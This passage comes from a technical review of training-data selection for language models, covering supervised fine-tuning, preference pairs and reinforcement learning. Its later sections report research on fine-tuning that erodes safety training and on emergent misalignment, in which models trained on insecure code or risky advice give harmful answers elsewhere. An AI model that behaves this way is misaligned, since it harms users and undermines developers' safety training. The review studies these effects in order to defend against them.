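| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| AMC23 (competition mathematics) | 82.5 | 85.0 |
| Olympiad (harder competition problems) | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 60.1 | 62.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 76.6 | 77.1 |

LeDAS matched or narrowly beat full training on every test. Its lead was one problem out of 40 on AMC23 and five questions out of 198 on GPQA-Diamond. Results for the smaller Qwen3-4B were similar. Both methods used the same number of training steps, so LeDAS didn't save training compute in these tests. It also chose a new half of the dataset each round, so it may have used far more than half over the whole run.

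The larger problem is that the language-model tests have no random baseline. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, training on a fixed random half gave 37.2% accuracy, but drawing a new random half every epoch gave 42.8%, close to the 45.0% for the full dataset. A changing random half might also have come close to full training on Nemotron-Math. LeDAS was clearly better on the photographs, at least, with 49.1% accuracy.

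### What each ingredient adds

None of these four methods covers all three questions:

| Method | Learnability | Challenge | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues (DIQ) | No | Rating by a classifier | Inner product of gradients |
| Jiang and colleagues | No | Shift in text embeddings | Movement towards the target embeddings |
| Dai and colleagues (DELT) | Fall in gradient size | No | Cosine with a target vector |
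| Gan and colleagues (LeDAS) | Fall in loss | Smoothed loss | No |

Experiments with individual scores suggest that one good score provides most of the benefit. With 1% of Huatuo, DIQ's best single score beat random selection by 2.5 points, and combining its scores added another 0.9. Gan and colleagues tested every combination of their three scores on Tiny-ImageNet. With half the data, accuracy was 48.0% for hardness alone, 48.2% for progress, 49.0% for deterioration and 49.1% for all three. Combining hardness with deterioration gave 47.9%, less than either alone.

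Other parts of LeDAS mattered more than the extra scores. Removing the learned weights lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, and removing the bonus for neglected examples lowered it by 1.0. This fits Pandia and colleagues' finding that coverage matters more than difficulty. DIQ, by contrast, has no step to stop it from choosing several near-copies that all score well.

A second score also takes extra compute. For DIQ, scoring the Huatuo dataset took about half as much compute as fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all of it, and three quarters of the scoring compute went to the gradients used to estimate influence. The difficulty ratings took less compute, and selecting by reasoning difficulty alone worked slightly better than selecting by influence alone.

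Combining scores should help most when their errors differ. But according to *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, scores from losses, embeddings and gradients all mostly reflect length and style on long reasoning solutions. If two scores both favour short answers, multiplying them strengthens the bias. A developer can check for this by measuring each score's correlation with length, and should test any combination against both random selection and the best individual score in it.

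## Preference pairs and reinforcement learning

The scores so far assume that each prompt comes with one answer for the model to imitate. Developers also train models on pairs of answers, one better than the other, and on tasks where the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Both methods produce losses and gradients for each example, but these mean something different from what they mean when the model imitates a single answer.

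### The loss on a pair

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. A person or another model has judged the chosen answer to be better. A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It compares the model with a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage of training, and computes a margin m:

m = β · [log p(chosen | x) − log p_ref(chosen | x)] − β · [log p(rejected | x) − log p_ref(rejected | x)]

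loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m)

The constant β scales the margin, which is positive if training has made the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69. The starting loss therefore can't distinguish hard pairs from easy ones, and a score based on the margin needs a model that has already trained on some pairs.

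The gradient of the loss is:

−β · σ(−m) · [∇log p(chosen | x) − ∇log p(rejected | x)]

The factor σ(−m) acts as a weight on the pair:

| Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use this weight to argue for training on hard pairs. A pair with a margin of 0 gets about four times the weight of a pair with a margin of 2, so the model should learn more from it. They compute the margins with a model already trained on preference data, and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. On four datasets, this selection beat five other methods, and beat training on the full dataset in more than two thirds of cases.

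This argument has the same gap as the one for hard examples in supervised fine-tuning, because a large gradient can point the wrong way. The weight is largest when the margin is negative, meaning the scoring model favours the rejected answer, and some of those pairs are mislabelled. Qi and colleagues call negative margins undesirable, but their ranking puts the pairs with the most negative margins first.

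### Pairs that are too hard

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, reach the opposite conclusion. They measure difficulty by the learned step, the earliest training step after which a pair's margin stays above 0.4. In their main experiments β is 0.01, so a margin of 0.4 requires a total shift of 40 in log-probability, for example 0.1 per token across two 200-token answers.

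Learned steps were computed only for pairs outside the training data, so memorisation didn't affect the measurements. Four models were each trained ten times on different subsets, and the same 300 test pairs were tracked in every run. The models learned the pairs in much the same order each time, which suggests that some pairs really are harder than others.

Finding the learned step requires an evaluation after every update, so Gao and colleagues use a validation loss instead. They split the dataset in half, train a model on each half, and measure the DPO loss of each pair under the model that wasn't trained on it. They average the results over three random splits. The validation loss had a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with the learned step.

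This is nearly the same procedure that Mindermann and colleagues used to compute the irreducible loss when they had no data to spare. If a pair has a high validation loss, the model can't get it right by learning from other pairs. So the validation loss, which Gao and colleagues call difficulty, also measures a lack of learnability.

The main experiments used supervised fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, and from a smaller, cleaner Argilla dataset of about 7,000 pairs. The researchers compared training on all the pairs in random order, all the pairs from easy to hard, and only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. Training on only the easier pairs gave better results in all eight combinations of model and dataset. On UltraFeedback, adding the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%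 overall. Sorting the easy pairs made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones.

Wrong labels are an obvious possible explanation. Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs and saw no improvement, but flipping them all would help only if more than half were wrong. In a better test on UltraFeedback, they flipped only the labels that a separate reward model judged wrong. This raised the win rate of two models by less than one point after correcting for answer length. Changing the learning rate didn't help either.

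Their explanation is that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5 on the Argilla pairs and fitted a curve to ten runs for each size. The 3-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 64% of the data, and the 14-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 81%.

Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, trains on the pairs with the lowest validation loss, from easy to hard. Using half of UltraFeedback, it raised Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 15.1% to 27.1%, and Llama-3-8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%. The best alternative training method reached 24.4% and 23.1%. Selective DPO's lead was larger without the length correction, because it tends to produce longer answers. Gao and colleagues chose to keep 50% of the pairs after seeing results on the same test prompts, though with a different judge, so the gain may be somewhat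 smaller on new prompts.

### Separating difficulty from other causes

Hard pairs differ from easy ones in many ways, including how often their labels are wrong. To separate these factors, *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, ICLR 2026) assumes access to an oracle reward model, which scores every answer correctly. It defines a pair as easier when the gap between its two answers' rewards is larger. Easier pairs improved performance more in DPO, reinforcement learning and reward model training, especially when the base model was small. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the compute. The advantage remained when the researchers added noise to the reward estimates.

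Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, also recommend pairs with a large gap. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for the probability that a judge prefers the better answer:

p(better answer preferred) = σ(reward gap)

The judge picks the better answer 95% of the time when the gap is 3, but only 55% of the time when it is 0.2, so the label is then little better than chance. Label noise is therefore one good reason to avoid small gaps, but the oracle experiments suggest there are others.

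The result from Qi and colleagues still looks like an exception, but the two groups may be measuring different things. The margin measures what one model has learned, while the reward gap measures how much better the chosen answer is. If the chosen answer is clearly better but the model hasn't learned to prefer it, the pair counts as easy by its large reward gap but hard by its small margin. Such a pair is probably very useful.

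### Influence on a validation set

The first-order estimate of influence, the inner product of two gradients, also works for the DPO loss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, used it to find out which pairs are worth keeping. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback for five epochs. At the checkpoint after each epoch, they computed every pair's influence on 3,000 validation pairs, sorted the training pairs into three equal groups, and continued training on each group separately. On 300 test pairs, the results were:

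- Training on the low-influence group raised the loss and pushed the average margin below zero.
- Training on the middle group lowered the loss and raised the margin.
- Training on the high-influence group kept raising the margin, but the loss fell only at first and then rose.

The average margin and the average loss can both rise if the model improves a few pairs a lot and makes others worse. Suppose two pairs both have a margin of 1, for an average loss of 0.31. If the margins change to 5 and −1, the average margin rises to 2, but the average loss also rises, to 0.66.

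The truncated influence function keeps a pair only if its influence lies between a lower and an upper limit. Zhang and colleagues argue that people disagree about which answers are better, so the validation gradient only roughly represents what people want, and the pairs that match it best lead to overfitting. This is plausible, but the upper limit may also help by removing pairs with very large gradients, much as the cosine does in LESS.

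Computing the influence of 5,000 pairs took ten hours for the Llama model, so Zhang and colleagues replaced influence with two scores that require only forward passes. One is the RHO score applied to the DPO loss, with a model trained on the validation set as the holdout model. The other is the margin m. Their method, LossDiff-IRM, keeps pairs in the middle range of both scores. It took five minutes on the same data.

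They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 64% of UltraFeedback pairs the method selected. On test prompts from the same source, the model beat its starting version in 84.0% of comparisons. The figures were 77.6% for the full dataset, 74.8% for a random 64%, and 64.3% for the pairs the method rejected.

The paper claims more broadly that a pair can help one model and harm another. Selecting pairs by GPT-4's scores raised the win rate on Vicuna-Bench, a small test, from 73.8% to 80.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered it from 62.1% to 52.2% for Qwen3-8B. The pairs that LossDiff-IRM selected also overlapped more for models from the same family than for unrelated ones. But selecting pairs by an external reward model, which doesn't account for the model being trained, improved both models on that test. For Llama on UltraFeedback, it reached 82.7%, most of the way to 84.0%. So the quality of a pair depends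 on both the model and the pair itself.

### Why half-solved tasks give the most signal

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each task, and a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A widely used method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

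If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the task.

To see how the signal depends on the success rate p, leave out the division by the standard deviation. Let G⁺ be the average gradient of the log-probability over correct answers, and G⁻ the average over wrong ones. Correct answers make up a share p of the total and have an advantage of 1 − p. Wrong answers make up a share 1 − p and have an advantage of −p. The expected update is therefore:

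p · (1 − p) · G⁺ + (1 − p) · (−p) · G⁻ = p(1 − p) · (G⁺ − G⁻)

The factor p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the reward, peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. It drops to 0.09 when p is 0.1 and to about 0.01 when p is 0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation replaces this factor with its square root, which peaks at the same point but falls more slowly, from 0.5 to 0.3 and then about 0.1 at the same values of p.

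Small groups further favor tasks the model solves about half the time. With eight answers per task, all the rewards are identical less than 1% of the time when the success rate is 50%, but 43% of the time when it is 10%. When the rewards are identical, the compute used to generate the answers is wasted.

However, the formula includes the difference G⁺ − G⁻ as well as p(1 − p). This difference shows how the model would have to change to favour correct answers over wrong ones, and it varies in size and direction from task to task. A task the model solves half the time therefore gives the most signal only if this difference is about as large as for other tasks, and even a strong signal may not help with the target.

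The formula also does not rule out training on hard tasks. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) reports gains of up to 47% from GRPO on the hardest 10% of examples, compared with 3% to 15% for easy ones. The hardest tenth of a pool can still contain tasks that the model occasionally solves, and its success rates on them may move towards one half as training improves the model.

### Weighting gradients by p(1 − p)

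Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LearnAlign*, call p(1 − p) learnability, although it describes the model at one moment and doesn't show whether its success rate will rise. Their method combines this number with the direction of the gradient, in four steps:

1. Train the model briefly on a small random part of the pool.
2. Have it answer every task several times, and compute V = p(1 − p) for each task.
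3. Compute each task's GRPO gradient g and compress it by random projection.
4. Score each pair of tasks i and j, average each task's scores over the whole pool, and keep the tasks with the highest averages.

The score for a pair of tasks is:

score(i, j) = Vᵢ · Vⱼ · cos(gᵢ, gⱼ)

V replaces the gradient's length, which would favour short answers. Suppose one task has a success rate of 0.5 and a typical cosine of 0.4 with the other tasks, while another has a success rate of 0.1 and a cosine of 0.9. If we ignore the other tasks' weights, the scores are 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 and 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.08, so the first task ranks higher.

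A model trained on 1,000 tasks selected from GSM8K reached 77.5% accuracy on that test, compared with 77.0% after training on the full dataset. The difference is within the margin of error, but matching the full dataset with 1,000 tasks is a good result. In a harder comparison, training on 1,000 of the roughly 17,000 tasks in a larger collection gave an average of 42.4% over five tests, compared with 44.9% for the full collection.

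LearnAlign has no target set, so it gives higher scores to tasks whose gradients resemble those of the rest of the pool. That makes sense if the pool mostly contains what the model should learn, but a typical task may not be useful if the pool is mostly irrelevant or has many faulty rewards.

### When the rewards are wrong

In *GradAlign*, Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) instead compare each task with a small set of trusted problems. Before each round of training, the current model answers both the trusted problems and the candidate tasks. The method then ranks the candidates by the cosine between each one's GRPO gradient and the average gradient of the trusted problems. They also prove that, when rewards are 0 or 1, dividing by their standard deviation doesn't change the expected direction of a task's gradient.

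One experiment tested the method on bad data by training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems, with the rewards for half of the tasks replaced by coin flips. It compared four ways of selecting tasks, one of which chose those with success rates closest to one half. The accuracy column gives the average on competition problems after 100 steps.

| Selection | Corrupted tasks at the start (%) | Corrupted tasks after 100 steps (%) | Accuracy (%) |
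|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.0 | 50.0 | 37.2 |
| Success rate closest to one half | 81.8 | 87.1 | 15.2 |
| LearnAlign | 33.5 | 47.5 | 39.1 |
| GradAlign | 17.8 | 29.9 | 44.4 |

The formula explains why mid-difficulty selection fails. Rewarding answers by coin flip gives a success rate of one half, which maximizes p(1 − p). But the answers with a reward of 1 are no better than the others, so G⁺ and G⁻ are equal on average and the expected update is zero. The actual updates are random noise with no consistent direction, so they tend to have a low cosine with the trusted gradient. The share of corrupted tasks probably grew during training because the model got better at the genuine tasks, moving their success rates away from one half, while the success rates of the corrupted tasks stayed near one half.

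This is close to the worst case for mid-difficulty selection, because the researchers set the false success rate at exactly one half. If a faulty checker rejected every answer, p would be 0 and mid-difficulty selection would avoid the task. A checker that accepts or rejects answers more or less at random is more dangerous, because it can put p in the middle range and get the task selected.

GradAlign also did well when the pool contained little relevant data. In one test, only 12% of the tasks came from the target, a number puzzle called Countdown. After 50 steps, accuracy on the puzzle was 34.0% with GradAlign, 28.2% with LearnAlign, 15.2% with mid-difficulty selection and 10.4% with random selection. With only ten trusted problems, GradAlign still reached 32.7%. Its advantage was much smaller on a large collection of ordinary web problems, where it averaged 47.1% and random selection averaged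 45.0%.

Yang and colleagues estimate that scoring adds about 65% to the compute needed for training. They also tried training directly on the trusted mathematics problems. The model improved on those problems but did not do as well on the test problems.

Developers without trusted problems can compare each example's gradient with the average gradient of its batch. In *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) drop an answer, or a preference pair in DPO, if its gradient has a negative inner product with that average. The average includes the example's own gradient, so a bad example can be kept because its gradient is very large. In a batch of eight, a gradient of length 3 adds 9/8 to its own inner product. A version that leaves out this term worked better in most of their tests. Both versions assume that most of the gradients in the batch point in a useful direction,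 which may not hold if most of the rewards are wrong.

### Learning from reward trajectories

A single success rate can't show whether training will improve a model's performance on a task. *Beyond Solvability* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) defines learnability as how much a task's reward should improve with further training, for a given model, training method and budget. It distinguishes this from solvability, the current success rate.

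To study it, they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on 2,048 mathematics tasks for 20 epochs and recorded the success rate on each task. They classed 41% of the tasks as learnable. The rest were tasks the model had already mastered, never learned or partly forgot. Training on the learnable tasks alone reached the same final accuracy as training on all the tasks, in 3.6 times fewer steps. The label "learnable" is broad, though, since it includes a group of tasks whose success rates hardly changed.

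The classification was fairly stable. The researchers trained two more models, each on 512 tasks, with 256 tasks in common. For the shared tasks, agreement on whether a task was learnable reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Recording every trajectory requires the long training run that selection is meant to improve, so their method, TrajVal, uses a shortcut. It trains the model on a random 512 tasks, about 3% of the main mathematics pool. It then measures the success rate on every task in the pool before and after this short run:

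score = (1 − rate before) · max(0, rate after − rate before)

sampling weight = max(score^0.3, 0.05)

A task that improves from 0.1 to 0.5 scores 0.36 and gets a weight of 0.74. One that improves from 0.8 to 0.95 scores 0.03 and gets a weight of 0.35. A task that stays at 0.1 scores 0 and gets the minimum weight of 0.05, so it still appears in training occasionally. TrajVal gave 67% of the total sampling weight to the 41% of tasks that were learnable, so on average a learnable task was about three times as likely to be sampled as one of the others.

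This resembles the drop in loss from before to after fine-tuning, but memorisation is much less of a problem because the short run leaves out nearly all of the tasks being scored.

To separate learnability from initial solvability, Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks into three groups by their starting success rate, p. They split each group into halves with larger and smaller improvements but the same average p, and trained a model on each half. The half with larger improvements gave better results in all three groups, for both mathematics and logic puzzles. In the hardest mathematics group, where both halves started below 0.2%, peak accuracy was 43.4% for the half with larger improvements and 33.8% for the other. A rule based on p(1 − p) would give these halves nearly identical scores. But accuracy averaged over the whole run differed by less than two points, so the gap in peak accuracy may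 overstate the benefit.

The complete method brought modest gains. For Qwen3-1.7B, peak accuracy on six mathematics tests was 41.1% with TrajVal and 39.7% with uniform sampling, averaged over two runs. TrajVal reached the uniform model's peak in about two thirds of the steps. A version that used only the starting success rate reached 40.8%, so solvability accounted for most of the gain in peak accuracy, and including the measured improvement mainly made training faster. Results also varied with the size of the short run. Using 256 tasks instead of 512 gave no gain in mathematics, and using 1,024 gave a peak of 40.2%. A better estimate should improve accuracy steadily, so chance probably plays a part in these differences.

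### Staying in the middle or moving on

Training only on tasks the model solves about half the time may not produce the best model, even if those tasks give the strongest signal at each step. Li, Chen and Lu (2026) tested this in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO. One version always trained on tasks where the current model got three to five of eight answers right. A staged version began with tasks where it got five to seven right and moved to harder bands whenever progress stalled. The table gives average test accuracy over three runs.

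| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO on all tasks | 64.4 |
| Medium band throughout (3–5 of 8 correct) | 64.5 |
| All tasks in a fixed order, from easy to hard | 65.2 |
| Staged, up to the moderately hard band (2–4 of 8) | 65.9 |
| Staged, after 100 more updates in the hardest band (1–3 of 8) | 64.1 |

Staying in the medium band was hardly better than ordinary training. Moving to the moderately hard band added 1.4 points, but the model lost all of that gain in the hardest band. All three runs showed the same pattern.

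The researchers gave the three unstaged versions an advantage by reporting the best test accuracy each reached at any point, while choosing the staged model's checkpoint without using the test set. The staged model beat the fixed easy-to-hard order by only 0.2 and 0.4 points in two of the runs and by 1.4 in the third. Much of the benefit may therefore come from moving towards harder tasks, even without measuring difficulty again during training.

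Difficulty did change a lot, though. Of the 270 tracked tasks that began in the medium band, only 56 (21%) were still there at the end of an ordinary GRPO run. The ranking from easy to hard was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between start and finish, which may be why the fixed order still worked.

Success rates estimated from eight answers are also noisy. A task with a true success rate of one half gets three to five correct answers only 71% of the time, so the medium band misses some tasks it should contain and includes others by chance. The study covers one small model on one set of school mathematics problems, and the best stopping point could be quite different for a larger model or harder problems.

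## Safe behaviour as the target

Developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful requests before they or their customers fine-tune it for a particular task. The later fine-tuning can weaken this safety training even if none of the new examples contains anything harmful. In principle, the influence formula can find the examples responsible. A developer could use safe answers as the target set and look for examples with negative inner products, or use harmful answers and look for positive ones. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) takes the second approach, comparing the gradients of insecure-code examples with those of harmful answers from models trained on such code.

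Both versions need a target set that anticipates the harm. A simpler method ignores the gradient's direction and uses only its size.

### Leaving out large gradients

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two models on 3,000 of the 15,000 examples in Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions and answers. They selected examples at random, by largest gradient norm, or by closeness to the median norm. They gave each model 520 harmful requests, and another model judged whether the answers were unsafe. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

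| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Closest to the median gradient | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Random | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Largest gradients | 18.4 | 15.1 |

The full method selects examples from each batch during training, in three stages:

1. Compute the loss of every example, and drop those more than one standard deviation from the batch average. About 68% remain.
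2. Compute the gradient norm of each remaining example.
3. Train on the examples closest to the median norm, up to 20% of the original batch.

In the invented case at checkpoint 1, the average loss is 1.73 and the standard deviation is 1.09. The first stage therefore drops A (already known) and D (the wrong answer), but also C (hard but sound). B and E remain. Both have a gradient norm of 1.0, so without a target set the method cannot rank B above E.

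In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned three models on four tasks in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows unsafe answers and task accuracy in per cent, averaged over the training stages and three random seeds.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B, unsafe | Qwen2.5-7B, tasks | Llama-3.1-8B, unsafe | Llama-3.1-8B, tasks | Qwen3-4B, unsafe | Qwen3-4B, tasks |
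|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7 | 59.1 | 44.2 | 46.5 | 16.6 | 54.2 |
| Random selection | 31.1 | 58.9 | 31.9 | 46.8 | 11.8 | 55.0 |
| Closest to the median gradient | 10.2 | 60.9 | 18.3 | 46.4 | 6.0 | 58.1 |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4 | 60.1 | 13.3 | 44.5 | 3.0 | 56.3 |

Random selection also led to fewer unsafe answers than training on everything, so part of the benefit comes from using less data. Compared with random selection, choosing examples near the median cut unsafe answers by 43% to 67%, with almost no loss of task accuracy on Llama and a gain on the two Qwen models. The figures for Llama vary a lot (a standard deviation of 17 points), which the researchers attribute to differences between the four stages. When the tasks came in two other orders, Llama gave unsafe answers to about 1% of requests with this method, compared with 7.8% and 15.5% with random selection.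 Computing the gradients made training take about 50% longer.

### Why gradient size might track the loss of safe behaviour

Bach and colleagues think that fine-tuning tends to return a model to its behaviour before safety training, because pretraining used far more text than safety training did. They think an example has a large gradient where safety training moved the model away from its earlier behaviour, so training on the example partly reverses that change.

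The models' outputs fit this explanation. After training on the examples with the largest gradients, Llama's output probabilities were closer to those of the pretrained model than after training on examples with gradients near the median (a divergence of 0.51 versus 0.68). They were also further from those of the safety-trained model that fine-tuning started from (0.14 versus 0.06).

The evidence from gradient directions is harder to accept. Bach and colleagues measured the cosine between each example's gradient and the direction from the safety-trained parameters back to the pretrained ones. In one part of the last layer of a Qwen model, the average was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for medium ones. They read this as preliminary support for their explanation. But training moves the parameters against the gradient, so by the published formula, a positive cosine means a training step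 moves the model away from the pretrained parameters. Unless the researchers reversed a sign in the calculation, this result counts slightly against their explanation.

They also tested whether large steps cause the damage. Gradient clipping, which shrinks any batch gradient above a set length, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe answers only from 36.7% to 31.2%. They conclude that particular examples cause the damage, not large steps as such. This is plausible, but the test is weak because the AdamW optimiser already rescales gradients, which cancels much of the effect of clipping.

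A simpler explanation is answer length. In a sample of 10,000 Dolly examples, answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the large-gradient group, 54.6 in the middle group and 201.7 in the small-gradient group. Many of the large-gradient examples were classification tasks or factual questions with brief answers. The models had learned to write long replies, so they assigned these short answers very low probability. Training on them may teach a model to answer at once, without the opening words of a refusal. If so, a developer could get some of the benefit by removing very short answers, without computing gradients. Comparing examples of equal length would test whether length explains the effect.

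Gradient size may also just measure how much an example changes the model. The models were safest without fine-tuning, and next safest when fine-tuned on the examples with the smallest gradients, which also taught them less about the tasks than examples with medium gradients did. The bound on forgetting from Prashant and colleagues suggests something similar, since it allows more damage to old abilities when a batch has a high loss.

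### SAFE-DRIFT

A large gradient does no harm if it changes only the behaviour that the developer wants to change. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) therefore supplements the usual target set with a reference set of prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same.

Let G be the gradient of the target loss and Δ the change in the parameters. SAFE-DRIFT looks for the change that lowers the target loss most without exceeding two limits:

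maximise −G · Δ, subject to ½ΔᵀFΔ ≤ ρ and ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the change small enough for the approximations to hold. The limit ρ is a budget for drift, the change in the model's answers to the reference prompts. F is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sensitive those answers are to each direction in the parameters:

F = average of s sᵀ, where s = ∇log p(y | x)

Here x is a reference prompt and y an answer drawn from the model itself. For small changes, ½ΔᵀFΔ is approximately the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new output probabilities, a standard measure of how much they differ. When both limits apply, the best change is:

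Δ* = −ε · (F + αI)⁻¹G / ‖(F + αI)⁻¹G‖

Multiplying by the inverse of F + αI, where I is the identity matrix, shrinks the change in directions that would affect the reference answers. The method sets α so that the change uses exactly the drift budget.

Suppose there are two parameters, the target gradient is (1, 1), and F is 9 for the first parameter and 0 for the second. Following the target gradient with ε = 0.1 changes both parameters by −0.071, which lowers the target loss by about 0.141 and causes a drift of 0.0225. With α = 1, the formula divides the first entry of the gradient by 10 and the second by 1, so the changes are −0.010 and −0.0995. The target loss then falls by 0.109, and the drift is 0.0004. This reduces the improvement by 23% and the drift by 98%.

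SAFE-DRIFT then adds examples one at a time so that their combined training step comes as close as possible to Δ*. To make this practical, it compresses every gradient to between 80 and 640 numbers, most of which describe the directions that affect the reference answers. With an unlimited drift budget, the method just follows the target gradient, as LESS does.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on OLMo-2-7B with three random seeds. The table shows changes in points from before to after fine-tuning in three of their four settings.

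| Setting | Test | Random | LESS | SAFE-DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Target: HumanEval | +13.6 | +11.6 | +13.2 |
| Coding | Protected: stereotyping (closer to 0 is better) | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Medicine | Target: MedQA | +3.3 | +2.1 | +1.5 |
| Medicine | Protected: truthfulness | −6.9 | −6.2 | −3.8 |
| Medicine | Protected: avoiding social bias | −2.6 | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Following instructions | Target: IFEval | +3.5 | +2.2 | +4.1 |
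| Following instructions | Protected: MMLU | −0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

In coding, SAFE-DRIFT improved the model nearly as much as random selection did, with less change in stereotyping. But the standard deviation of the stereotyping result was 0.7 points, larger than the gap between the two methods. In medicine, SAFE-DRIFT left the model more truthful than the other methods did, but the model also learned the least medicine. Training less could produce a similar trade-off, so a fair test would compare the methods at the same medical score.

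The researchers attribute the medical result to overlap between the target and the protected behaviour. 77% of the candidates helped the target partly through directions that also affected the protected behaviour, so avoiding those directions meant losing useful examples. The figure was only 8% in the fourth setting, which trained the model on emotional-support conversations. Fine-tuning there also improved the model's mathematics, most of all with SAFE-DRIFT, so there was little harm to prevent.

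The strongest evidence comes from a comparison with replay, which mixes reference examples into the training data to preserve old behaviour. In the coding setting, SAFE-DRIFT gave a larger improvement and less drift than other selection methods combined with replay, even though it never trained on the reference set.

However, none of these settings tests whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The method should apply to refusals if the reference set contains harmful prompts, but it protects only the behaviour that set represents. It also preserves the model's original behaviour, good or bad, so if the model already stereotypes people, keeping its stereotyping score constant preserves the stereotyping.

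### Training loss as a warning sign

The methods described so far mostly deal with harmless data. Data that teach a model bad behaviour in one area can make it behave badly in very different areas too. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may give harmful answers to someone who says they are bored. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied how emergent misalignment relates to training loss. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules. They measured each run's final loss on the training data and asked the resulting model questions outside finance. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100, with 100 for the best behaviour.

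Runs that had learned the financial advice more thoroughly behaved worse elsewhere. On 320 questions designed to reveal harmful behaviour, the correlation between the logarithm of the training loss and the behaviour score reached 0.86. It is positive because lower losses went with lower behaviour scores. With the raw loss, the correlation was 0.75 to 0.84 on those questions and about 0.51 on 200 everyday questions.

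The researchers hoped to find a schedule that let the model learn the advice without the wider harm, but they found no clear sign of one. On the 320 questions, no run scored more than about two points above a run with a higher loss.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) offers a reason. A model can fit bad data by behaving badly in general or by behaving badly only on the subject of the data. The general solution reaches a lower loss, so ordinary training tends to find it. Researchers can get the narrow solution by adding a penalty for changes in the model's other answers. This penalty serves a similar purpose to SAFE-DRIFT's drift budget.

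This is a problem for learnability scores, because methods such as *DavIR* treat a larger drop in loss as a sign of good training data. All the runs started from the same model and used the same data, so a lower final loss means a larger drop. Here, a larger drop meant that the model had learned more of the harmful behaviour. If every answer in a dataset follows the same bad pattern, the answers are easy to learn and will score well.

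But a large drop in loss is not a warning on its own, because useful data also produce one. It shows how strongly a dataset has affected the model, and developers need other tests to find out whether the effect is good. The correlation also compares whole runs with one model and one dataset, so it doesn't show that the most learnable examples within a dataset do the most damage.

Even the content of the data only partly predicts whether fine-tuning on it will cause misbehaviour. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on chemistry answers that people wrote for a public question site. The most downvoted answers caused more misbehaviour on unrelated questions than the most upvoted ones, but the upvoted answers caused some too. Part of the harm may therefore come from fine-tuning weakening earlier safety training, as it did with Dolly.

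### Removing examples without removing the trait

Even if a score finds the examples that cause a bad trait, deleting them may not remove it. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried deletion, and it often failed. They had good reason to try it, because Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* had traced most safety-relevant traits of Gemini models to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not to reinforcement learning.

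In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* (June 2026), Josh Engels and Neel Nanda consider seven possible reasons:

- Mild versions of the trait get past the filter, and the model generalises from them.
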